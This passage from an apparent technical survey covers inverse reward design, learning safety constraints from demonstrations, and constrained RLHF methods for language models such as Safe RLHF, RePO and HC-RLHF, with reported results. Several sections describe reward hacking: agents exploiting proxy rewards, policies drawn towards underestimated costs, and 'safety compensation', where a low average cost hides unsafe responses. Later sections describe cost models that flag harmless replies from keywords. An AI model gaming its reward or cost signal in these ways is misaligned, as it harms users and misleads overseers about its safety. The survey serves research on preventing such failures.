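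Multiplying likelihoods can also produce misplaced confidence if one source is misleading. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, propose spreading the posterior over a wider range of rewards when two sources conflict, which makes it less informative.

Another approach is to ask the designer to compare rewards even when none of them leads to the behaviour she wants. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), Alice's program books the right flight in testing, so she doesn't notice that her reward lacks a penalty for overnight flights. The program then asks her to choose between a reward that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but choosing the $8 one reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. If a designer who makes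 no mistakes picks the best of ten possible rewards, she can give only ten different answers, whereas comparing them in pairs can produce any of 3,628,800 rankings.

The program picks the query that maximises the expected information gain:

H[answer] − E[H[answer | w*]]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula favours questions whose answers the program can't predict but Alice could give reliably. In simulations, after about five questions, even randomly chosen small queries led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design, and active selection reduced regret further. But all the questions concern behaviour in one training environment. If that environment has no lava, no answer can reveal the lava weight, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge.

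*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the program propose new environments to the person writing the reward. Fourteen robotics experts wrote rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. Their rewards caused fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, when they used this method than when they were given random environments or ones that looked difficult. Some of the most useful proposals looked easy, including a nearly empty road where the current reward made the car crash. But the program can propose only what its simulator can generate, so a person still has to think of hazards the simulator leaves out.

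Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, groups the environments that a robot meets after deployment into batches and asks the same question about each environment in a batch, while a cautious planner controls the robot. In simulated grids with five environments per batch, the method identified the true reward after 30 answers with five questions per batch, and after 15 with one question per batch and more batches. With ten environments per batch, it needed 10 answers. Questions about a single environment brought the robot close to the best return after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. When each batch introduced new features, the batch method needed about 40 answers. A program that knew the true reward gave all these answers, so the figures don't show how well people would answer the questions.

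### Where the inference and the caution fail

A robot that plans for the worst avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold, just as the minimax-optimal policy never risks the left-hand path. This caution does little harm when one cell in twenty is new, but when most features are new, the robot finds hardly any route acceptable. In Liampas's tests, cautious robots tended to stay near the start and collected much less reward until the questions had almost determined the reward function.

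Of the four cautious planners that Liampas compared, the best subtracted the variance of the reward from its average. But this rule can make a robot choose a certain loss over a harmless gamble. Suppose one action always gives −5 and another gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The gamble has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20, and the robot takes the certain loss. Worst-case planning would avoid this mistake.

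The inference also depends on β. In the grass example, the probability that grass has no penalty is 25% if β = 0.1, 6% if β = 1 and about 0.002% if β = 5. Mindermann and colleagues warn that setting β too low wastes information and setting it too high can lead to overfitting. Changing β can't correct Alice's systematic mistakes.

The set of candidate rewards must also contain something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would fit. Mindermann and colleagues tested a similar case where the true reward depended on products of features but the program's candidate rewards were all linear. The program's uncertainty became low, but its regret on new environments was still high. Cautious planning offers little protection here because all the sampled rewards can share the same error.

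In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) question whether there is a single true reward to find. They describe a supervisor mistaken about which of two switches leads to a safe state. Every reward she considers correct makes the robot press the wrong switch, and they conclude that this rules out inverse reward design. That conclusion seems too strong, because the example depends on rewarding the press of a switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attach rewards to states, and a reward for being in the safe state works whichever switch leads there. But the example does show that inverse reward design assumes Alice pictures the training environment as the program models it. The program works out φ̃ from its own model, so if Alice pictured the environment differently, the program will infer that she wanted behaviour she never expected.

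The computation needed for planning also limits the method. To choose one new environment, He and Dragan's program solves a planning problem for every combination of sampled reward and candidate environment. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, that is 100,000 plans. This is feasible for a simplified car, but not if each plan requires training a large neural network.

### Language models

The closest work on language models uses the cautious planning but not the inference. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes methods that train several reward models and rate each answer by the lowest score any of them gives it, or by the average score minus a multiple of the variance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty when a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Several reward models can share a mistake, as the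 plant-watering robot's networks could, whereas the Lavaland robot can use the fact that its training map had no lava.

Language models also write reward functions. Eureka, a system described in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), generates reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the results. Like Alice's proxy, such code has passed tests only in particular environments, so inverse reward design could apply to it too. *IR3* (2026) addresses the related problem of inferring which reward an RLHF-trained model has learned, including any unintended shortcuts, by comparing its answers with those of baseline models.

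Language models have an advantage over the Lavaland robot because they have read about lava. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models text versions of small safety gridworlds without explaining the goal. The models recognised lava, but this didn't guarantee safe behaviour. On a task where the layout changed, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, averaged about −34 (the maximum is about 40), partly because it misjudged its position relative to the safe gap. In a boat-racing task, explaining the goal raised one model's true score from −9 to 22 (the maximum is about 45). Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, which widened the gap between that reward and the true one.

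## Learning the constraints as well as the reward

When many tasks share the same limits, a program can learn those limits from people once and reuse them for new goals. This weakens the objection by Laidlaw and colleagues that constraints only move the difficulty.

A learned rule transfers best when it is kept as a limit rather than turned into a penalty in the reward. The courier from the earlier example earns 1 for a slow trip and 3 for a fast one, and may go fast on at most a quarter of trips. With a penalty of 2 per fast trip, both kinds of trip are worth 1. If a new customer pays 6 for a fast trip, it is still worth 4 after the penalty, so the courier always goes fast. A limit on the share of fast trips would still hold the courier to a quarter.

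*Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lindner, 2023) illustrates the difference between a penalty and a limit with a car rewarded for holding a certain speed. When other cars block the road, a car penalised for getting too close weighs the penalty against the speed reward and tries to squeeze through, while a car with a limit on how close it can get stops.

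### Limits revealed by forgone reward

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually takes the demonstrators' reward as given and infers their constraints from their behaviour. If a driver who wants to arrive quickly always goes around a park when a road through it would be faster, the park is probably off limits.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, describe the usual statistical model, which is the maximum-entropy formula with one change. A forbidden trajectory has no probability at all:

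P(ξ | F) = exp(G(ξ)) / Z(F) if ξ avoids F, and 0 otherwise

F is the set of forbidden states and actions, and Z(F) is the sum of exp(G) over all permitted trajectories. Forbidding something that nobody did makes Z(F) smaller, so everything people did becomes more probable.

Suppose the road through the park has a return of 3, the main road 2 and the ring road 1, and the driver takes the main road ten times. With no limits, the model gives the main road a probability of 24% on each trip. Forbidding the park raises this to 73%, which makes the ten trips about 57,000 times as probable. Forbidding the ring road as well makes them another 23 times as probable, even though its low return already explains why the driver avoids it. A method that only maximised this probability would therefore forbid everything that nobody did. To avoid this, programs look for a small set of prohibitions that explains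 most of the behaviour, and someone has to decide how small the set should be.

It is also unclear which part of a forbidden trajectory breaks a limit. Peng and Billard's program generates trajectories that earn clearly more than the demonstrator did, and they assume that each one breaks a limit. The program then marks the states furthest from any demonstrated state as forbidden. The engineer sets the minimum distance, and at zero the program again forbids nearly everything outside the demonstrations. Peng and Billard acknowledge that this choice can be tricky, since infinitely many sets of limits fit the data.

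Many methods find these higher-reward trajectories by trying them, which may be dangerous. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. Their program learns a model of the robot's movement from the demonstrations, then uses it to find small changes that would have increased the reward. It also uses the fact that Lagrange multipliers are zero wherever a constraint has slack. If an expert didn't make a small change that would have increased the reward, some constraint must have been binding at that point. In simulated robot tasks, this method led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets, and needed less data. However, the learned model must be accurate slightly outside the demonstrations, where it has no data.

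All these methods also assume that the known reward is correct. If it omits a driver's fear of dogs, the methods cannot tell whether the driver avoids the park out of fear or because of a ban.

### Staying near the demonstrations

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that doesn't infer the constraints. It is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. A classifier estimates how likely each state is to come from the demonstrations. The agent receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty instead in unfamiliar ones. Training also pushes the estimated value of actions in an unfamiliar state below that of the most similar demonstrated step, so that the agent doesn't go there for a large reward.

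SafeQIL judges safety one step at a time because judging whole trajectories can be too strict. Some earlier methods multiply the probabilities that each step is safe, so a trajectory of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be safe, scores only 37%.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks and trained each method three times:

| Task | No constraint: reward, cost | SafeQIL: reward, cost | Human: reward, cost |
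|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals past obstacles | 27.5, 49.2 | 5.3, 34.2 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 58.8, 392.2 | 27.1, 29.3 | 24.3, 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5, 299.3 | −3.8, 70.1 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5, 245.4 | −0.6, 57.2 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92%, but its results are still poor. The human never broke a limit and got more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, so staying within the limits did not require accepting less reward. On the circling task, an older method that does infer the limits had a cost of only 5.5 with nearly the same reward as SafeQIL.

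### Why an inferred reward can't replace a limit

In most recorded behaviour, the demonstrators' rewards are unknown too. Lindner and colleagues prove that it can be unsafe to ignore the constraints and infer one reward that explains everything the demonstrators did.

For example, going fast on a quarter of trips can be optimal for the courier only if fast and slow trips earn the same reward. Going fast on every trip is then optimal too, and that puts the courier at four times the limit. No amount of data helps, because the program has already found the only kind of reward that fits.

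Maximum-entropy inference avoids the tie by treating the fast trips as noise. It assigns slow trips a reward that is higher by log 3 (about 1.10), so a policy optimised for that reward never goes fast. This policy stays within the limit only by luck. If the limit had been 0.75, the courier would have gone fast on three quarters of trips. The same formula would then have assigned fast trips the higher reward, again by 1.10, and the optimised policy would have broken the limit by always going fast.

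Splitting the reward into a personal part and a shared penalty doesn't solve the problem either. A courier who earns 3 for a fast trip needs a penalty of 2 to make a quarter optimal, and one who earns 5 needs a penalty of 4. Lindner and colleagues prove that a single shared penalty may not exist even if the program is given everyone's rewards.

### Mixing safe behaviour

Their own method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), needs no rewards from the demonstrators. It describes each demonstrator by the averages of some features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. Choosing between two policies at random at the start gives a weighted average of their costs, so if both are within a limit, the mixture is too. This is true for every limit at once, so the program doesn't need to know what the limits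 are or how many there are. CoCoRL uses this fact in three steps:

1. It plots each demonstrator's feature averages as a point and constructs the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.
2. It turns each flat face of the hull into a cost with a threshold, which gives an ordinary CMDP.
3. It solves this CMDP for whatever new reward the user provides.

Every policy inside the hull is safe if the demonstrators were safe, even if they pursued their own goals badly. If one courier goes fast on 10% of trips and another on 25%, the hull contains every share from 10% to 25%. When the new reward favours slow trips, CoCoRL still goes fast on 10% of them, although never going fast would incur less cost, because the demonstrations can't rule out a minimum speed among the hidden limits. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe, because the true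 limits might be exactly the faces of the hull.

We can infer more about the constraints if each demonstrator is optimal for their own linear reward. If the faster courier prefers 25% to 10%, they would also prefer 30% to 25%, so a constraint must forbid 30%. By the same reasoning, the slower courier, who prefers 10% to 25%, must be obeying a minimum. But if that courier is just inattentive, this conclusion is wrong, though the hull is still safe.

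The optimality assumption also gives a convergence theorem. If the new reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards, the chance of losing any return compared with the best safe policy is at most δ after

k ≥ log(δ/v) / log(1 − δ/v)

demonstrations, where v is the largest number of corners that the true safe set can have. With ten corners and δ = 0.1, that is 459 demonstrations. The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features, and with 1,000 corners the formula requires about 92,000. A second theorem covers Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, but with six features, β = 1 and γ = 0.99 its bound exceeds 10²⁶⁰.

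CoCoRL needed far fewer demonstrations in practice. Lindner and colleagues tested it in 100 random ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them. It was consistently safe, and its return approached the best safe return as it received more demonstrations. None of the methods based on inferring rewards learned safe policies, even one that knew the demonstrators' rewards. Choosing the best demonstrated policy worked equally well at first but became unsafe when the researchers changed how reliably the agent's actions took effect. CoCoRL remained safe because it limits a policy's feature averages instead of copying demonstrated actions.

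In a driving simulator, the program learned from cars turning left or right at a junction and then had to go straight on. In another test, it learned among cautious drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. It needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high return. With fewer, the solver sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car defaulted to standing still before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. Every policy the solver found inside the hull was safe. Policies from inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

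CoCoRL assumes that the demonstrations obey the limits, as these computer-generated ones did. One reckless courier who always goes fast would extend the hull to 100% fast trips. Careful couriers can have the same effect if the program has too little data on them. If ten couriers each go fast on a quarter of their trips and the program has data on one trip by each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of those trips is fast, and the program would then estimate that courier's share of fast trips at 100%. More trips reduce the problem. A smaller hull that allows for sampling error can prevent it with high probability, but that hull may be empty when there is little data.

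CoCoRL also depends on the features capturing whatever makes behaviour unsafe. If they count fast trips but not where they happen, the new policy could make all its fast trips past a school.

### When the learned cost is wrong

Suppose a cost model has learned that a fast trip costs 0.5, half its true cost, and the threshold is still 0.25. The solver's policy then has the courier go fast on half of all trips. Its return is 2 and its learned cost is 0.25, but its true cost is 0.5, twice the threshold. The Lagrange multiplier can't correct this, because it responds only to the learned cost. If the learned cost is instead twice the true cost, the courier goes fast on only an eighth of trips, and the return is 1.25 rather than the 1.5 achievable with the correct cost.

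The scale of the cost matters only relative to the threshold, so halving both would do no harm. The location of the errors also matters, because optimisation draws the policy towards actions whose cost the model underestimates, just as it draws the policy towards errors in a proxy reward. If a back alley is as fast and as costly as the courier's fast route but the model gives it a cost of zero, the courier uses it on every trip. The true cost is then four times the limit, even if the model is right about everything else.

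A safety margin helps if the errors have a known bound. If the learned cost is never more than e below the true cost, limiting the learned cost to d − e keeps the true cost within d. For the halved cost, however, e is 0.5, which is more than the threshold d.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) show that costs learned from comparisons can be too low. People say which of two runs is safer and label each run safe or unsafe. The program fits a Bradley–Terry model to these answers, with a cost of zero marking the limit. Such a model can match every answer and still underestimate the average cost. Suppose nine runs have a true cost of 10, the tenth has a cost of 200, and the limit on the average is 20. The true average is 29, which is above the limit. A model that scores the safe runs at −1 and the unsafe one at +1 gets every label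 right, but its average is −0.8, which is below zero and so counts as safe.

Their method, PbCRL, trains the model to score unsafe runs above a margin δ, which makes the rare bad runs count for more. It also asks for new labels on the policy's own runs during training. On three navigation tasks, they compared it with an ordinary Bradley–Terry cost model, with an older method called RLSF that learns a yes-or-no cost, and with a solver that knew the true costs. Each cell gives the true cost, followed by the return:

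| Task (limit) | True costs known | PbCRL | Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.7, 23.5 | 18.5, 23.4 | 27.0, 24.3 | 8.2, 5.8 |
| Push (35) | 36.2, 4.8 | 34.9, 3.2 | 41.9, 4.1 | 20.1, 1.1 |
| Button (40) | 38.3, 9.0 | 37.5, 8.7 | 50.8, 9.0 | 4.3, −2.0 |

The ordinary model exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%, while RLSF apparently overestimated the cost and lost most of the return. Without the new labels, PbCRL's cost on the Goal task was 22.7, also above the limit.

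PbCRL depends on the choice of margin, as well as on correct labels and a known task reward. Li and colleagues assume the labels contain no errors, but even error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the costs. A label shows whether a run is over the limit, but not by how much, so the data can't determine whether a run over the limit has a cost of 200 or 2,000. A margin of 1 worked best and a margin of 2 was too cautious, but Li and colleagues could judge this only because the simulator provided the true costs.

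The cost model doesn't have to be equally accurate everywhere. Lindner considers a car manufacturer choosing among controllers. The manufacturer knows each controller's travel time but has to ask passengers which ones feel safe. It can ignore any controller slower than the best acceptable one, whether or not it feels safe. Fast controllers close to the safety limit are difficult to judge, because halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

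### Limits shared by people with different goals

In ordinary preference data, nobody separates safety from everything else they want. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that each person's reward consists of a personal part and a shared penalty K for every unsafe step. They prove that a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks every safe run above every unsafe one if

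K > 2L · max |personal reward|

where L is the number of steps in a run. With 50 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, one unsafe step must be worse than losing 100 points. That may describe driving into a pedestrian, but not driving slightly too fast, which many people accept to save time.

The model also learns the goals of the people who supply the comparisons. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned ranking becomes exactly that group's ranking. With ten possible runs, any share above 90% is enough. In one experiment, most users wanted a simulated robot to stand still, a minority wanted it to run, and everyone wanted it to avoid certain areas. The majority supplied ten times as much data as the minority. The learned reward ranked safe runs above unsafe ones but overrated standing still, so adding it to the reward for a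 new task would discourage the robot from moving.

Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their program learns a set of skills from the crowd's preferences, and a second policy chooses among the skills to maximise the new task's reward. In simulation, this greatly reduced safety costs, with task performance comparable to that of methods given the true safety signal. The approach resembles CoCoRL's mixtures, but CoCoRL's proof covers only a program that picks one safe policy at the start and keeps to it, not one that switches between skills along the way. For example, overtaking a lorry and staying behind it can both be safe, but changing from one to the other halfway through may not be.

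## Training language models with separate reward and cost models

Developers of a language model can separate safety from other goals from the start by asking raters a separate question about safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first to combine this idea with a constrained solver for language models. It used Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model far weaker than today's, but most later methods keep the paper's set-up and change one part. The prompt x serves as the state and a whole response y as the action, so the return is the average reward of a response.

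### Two questions about each pair of responses

Crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer counts as more helpful than a refusal that mentions the legal risks, but the refusal counts as more harmless. A rater who could give only one overall preference would have to weigh helpfulness against harm.

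Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels somewhat more consistent. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on a single overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

The reward model is fitted to the helpfulness comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model's loss also uses the safety labels. If y₁ is the more harmful response of a pair, the loss is

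−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ C(x, y₂))

where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term can't tell the program where safety ends, because adding a constant to both costs leaves it unchanged. The other two terms compare each response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the border and has a cost of zero. Suppose the unsafe response has a cost of 1.5 and the safe one −0.5. The loss is then 0.80. Adding 1 to both costs puts the safe response on the wrong side of zero and raises the loss to 1.18.

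### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues then maximised the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost, using PPO-Lagrangian. They ran the process three times. In each round they collected several responses per prompt from the current model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models and ran the constrained optimisation. From the second round on, researchers also tried by hand to get harmful answers from the model, and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set.

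Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

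These large improvements don't isolate the effect of the constraint, since three rounds of new labels and attacks would probably have helped any method. Some of the evaluation prompts also came from the same attacks as the training prompts. A more direct test used the responses from the first round but asked raters for a single overall preference. Ordinary RLHF on those preferences made the model notably more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

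### Fixed weights and what developers have published

Dai and colleagues also trained models on R − νC with seven fixed weights ν between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, some fixed weight should do as well as the adaptive weight λ, because the constrained problem has an optimal Lagrange multiplier. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come from how λ changes during training, or from the best fixed weight lying between the seven tested.

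An adaptive multiplier is easier to set than a fixed weight. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take images as well as text. With a fixed weight, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme weights produced gibberish. With an adaptive multiplier, the win rates for helpfulness and safety both stayed near 70% whatever the multiplier's starting value. But plain updates to the multiplier could make the model collapse, so Ji and colleagues capped it. While the multiplier is at its cap, it acts as a fixed weight, and the model is not guaranteed to meet the cost limit.

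Developers of chat models have described several ways of balancing helpfulness and safety. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) review some of them in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used one reward model, which learned the trade-off from raters' overall preferences. Anthropic also used one reward model for its 2022 assistant, but trained it on separate datasets for helpfulness and safety. DeepMind's Sparrow (2022) and OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) added up scores from separate sources.

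Accounts of Meta's Llama 2 (2023) differ. Dai and colleagues group it with methods that need hand-set weights, whereas Chittepu and colleagues list it once among heuristic combinations of two reward models and once among methods that use the safety model as a constraint. The distinction matters because a hand-set weight determines how much harm counts against reward, but does not limit the amount of harm as a constraint would. All these systems date from 2022 to 2024, so they are weak evidence of how developers train their current models.

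### How an average lets unsafe responses through

Dai and colleagues started with a stricter rule, C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and response. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every response. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so it could hardly satisfy the stricter rule anyway.

The replacement is much weaker, because safe responses have negative costs. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of +8, the average is −0.1 and the model passes. If the nine costs fall to −2, the tenth can rise to +17 with the same average, so the model can become more dangerous by making its safe responses safer. A limit on the average therefore doesn't limit how often bad outcomes can occur, although it does in the courier example, where costs are never negative.

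Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". They took a model whose average cost was below the threshold although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training it further with the average constraint did not make it safer, because it already met that constraint.

Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), counts only the violations:

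maximise E[R(x, y) − λ max(C(x, y), 0)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the example, the nine safe responses now contribute nothing and the tenth contributes 8, so the average violation is 0.8. This average can reach zero only if every response is safe. The program trains on the reward alone for safe responses and on a mixture of reward and cost for unsafe ones.

Since the average violation is never negative, λ can only rise. No policy can be strictly inside this limit, so the theorem on zero duality gap doesn't apply, and λ might have to grow indefinitely. Peng and colleagues cap λ. With λ at a cap of 5, for example, a response with a cost of 0.1 would still improve the penalised objective if it increased the reward by more than 0.5.

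They compared RePO with the released Safe RLHF model, using two judges. One was the cost model that had supplied the training signal, and the other was GPT-4, on a partly different set of prompts:

| Model | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |

Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.5, far below zero, but more than 9% of its responses had a positive cost. The second column is more convincing evidence for RePO because GPT-4 was not used in training. It also shows that the cost model used in training can overstate a method's safety gains. Safe RLHF raised the share of safe responses by 47 percentage points according to the cost model but by 27 according to GPT-4. For RePO, the gains were 52 and 48 points.

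### Testing the average before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that a model may meet the limit on its training prompts only by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside. It trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. It then runs the finished model on the m prompts it set aside and computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

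U = average + t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution that depends on the allowed failure probability δ. If U is above the threshold, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. If the sample averages are roughly normal, the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold is at most δ.

With δ = 0.1, the ten responses in the example have U = 1.14, so the model fails. If the test instead had 10,000 responses in the same proportions, nine at −1 for every one at +8, U would be about −0.07 and the model would pass, although a tenth of its responses would still be unsafe. More data makes the estimate of the average more certain, but the average can be below zero even when some responses are unsafe.

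In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the probability of seeing no failures in 30 trials would have been about 4%, so the result barely supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show that the test would catch an unsafe one. GPT-4 separately compared the responses of HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF to 100 prompts, and judged HC-RLHF's less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times.

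The threshold is also less meaningful than it looks, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without safety labels. Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so a certificate that the average cost is below zero doesn't mean that the average response is on the safe side of any boundary that raters set.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

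One way around an uncertain zero is to compare the new model's costs with those of a reference model, since a constant added to both then cancels. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, do this for the whole distribution. Their method, RAD, sorts each model's responses by cost and compares the two lists position by position. Write Q(q) for the cost below which a fraction q of the responses fall. The constraint is

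∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

where w(q) sets how much each position counts. Equal weights treat all positions alike, while weights based on conditional value at risk (CVaR) count only the most costly responses.

The constraint adds up the improvements at positions where the new model is better and ignores the positions where it is worse. Suppose κ is 10, the value used in the experiments, and all positions count equally. If costs fall by 12 for nine tenths of the responses and rise by 200 for the worst tenth, the left-hand side is 10.8 and the model passes. Its average cost has risen by 9.2, so a limit on average cost would have been stricter. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee requires that no position be worse, and they report that worse positions typically disappear as training converges. Putting the weight on the worst responses makes it harder for such a model to pass.

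The results fit that reasoning. The cost model rated 97% of a three-billion-parameter model's responses safe after training with CVaR weights, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF and 55% before reinforcement learning. The figure was 92% with equal weights and 88% with the weight concentrated around a single position. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost, but its worst responses had a lower cost, as intended.

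The differences were smaller when an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and lost on 24.9%, a gap well within the variation between training runs. A version whose weights rise gradually towards the worst responses did better, winning on 30.4% and losing on 20.7%.

### Doing without a cost model or without training

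Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. It uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty reveals its reward. If π_r is the best policy for reward R, then R(x, y) equals β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The same formula holds for R − λC and its best policy π. Subtracting one from the other gives

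C(x, y) = (β/λ) log [π_r(y | x) / π(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels whenever raters compare two responses to the same prompt. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, therefore train π_r on the helpfulness comparisons and then train π on the harm comparisons, without a cost model. They also prove bounds on how far errors in the learned preferences can lower the reward or push the cost over the limit, though the limit is still on the average cost. They point out that earlier direct methods either had no such guarantee or relied on awkward assumptions, such as knowing the right multiplier in advance.

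*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes LARA, a method that does not change the model's weights. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and LARA returns the one with the highest R − λC. Suppose one response has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of 0. LARA returns the first if λ is below 0.5 and the second if it is above.

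To choose λ, the program samples responses to a small set of prompts and minimises

g(λ) = β E_x[log E_y exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β)] + λd

where y comes from the fixed model and d is the threshold. This is the dual function from the general constrained problem, which has a closed form here because of the KL penalty. Its slope at λ is d minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ. The program can therefore find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval, and an engineer who wants a stricter threshold only has to repeat the search.

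For a small Llama model, the search gave λ = 0.6. Lower values violated the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. LARA had the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that don't retrain the model, but Safe RLHF did better.

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, however, changing λ made hardly any difference, even between 0 and 0.6. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the reward and cost models they used for evaluation. That is plausible, but it is also possible that the penalty on cost removed responses that cost models score as harmful without making the rest much safer.

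### When the cost model is wrong

All these guarantees apply to the learned cost on prompts like those in the tests. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee could fail if harmful requests became more common after release, or if users reworded them to avoid detection. An error in the cost model is harder to notice because it affects both training and testing.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of Safe RLHF's cost model with human verdicts on responses to XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts, some harmful and others harmless but containing alarming words. Safe RLHF's responses scored 0.89 when people judged them and 0.07 when the cost model did. The cost model rated as unsafe a reply that recommended calling a locksmith, and even a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". On another 1,000 prompts,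 it rated only 94 of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, although experts confirmed that at least 714 were.

Pandit and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which the examples support, is that the cost model reacts to keywords. The second is that comparisons outweigh the safety labels, because six responses give 15 comparisons but only six labels. The second explanation seems wrong for the loss that Dai and colleagues published. That loss includes two label terms for each comparison, so the labels gain weight as fast as the comparisons do.

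The size of the error is also uncertain. In Peng and colleagues' test, a Safe RLHF cost model rated about 91% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 9% here. The prompts were different, but a gap that wide suggests the two teams may also have interpreted the scores differently.

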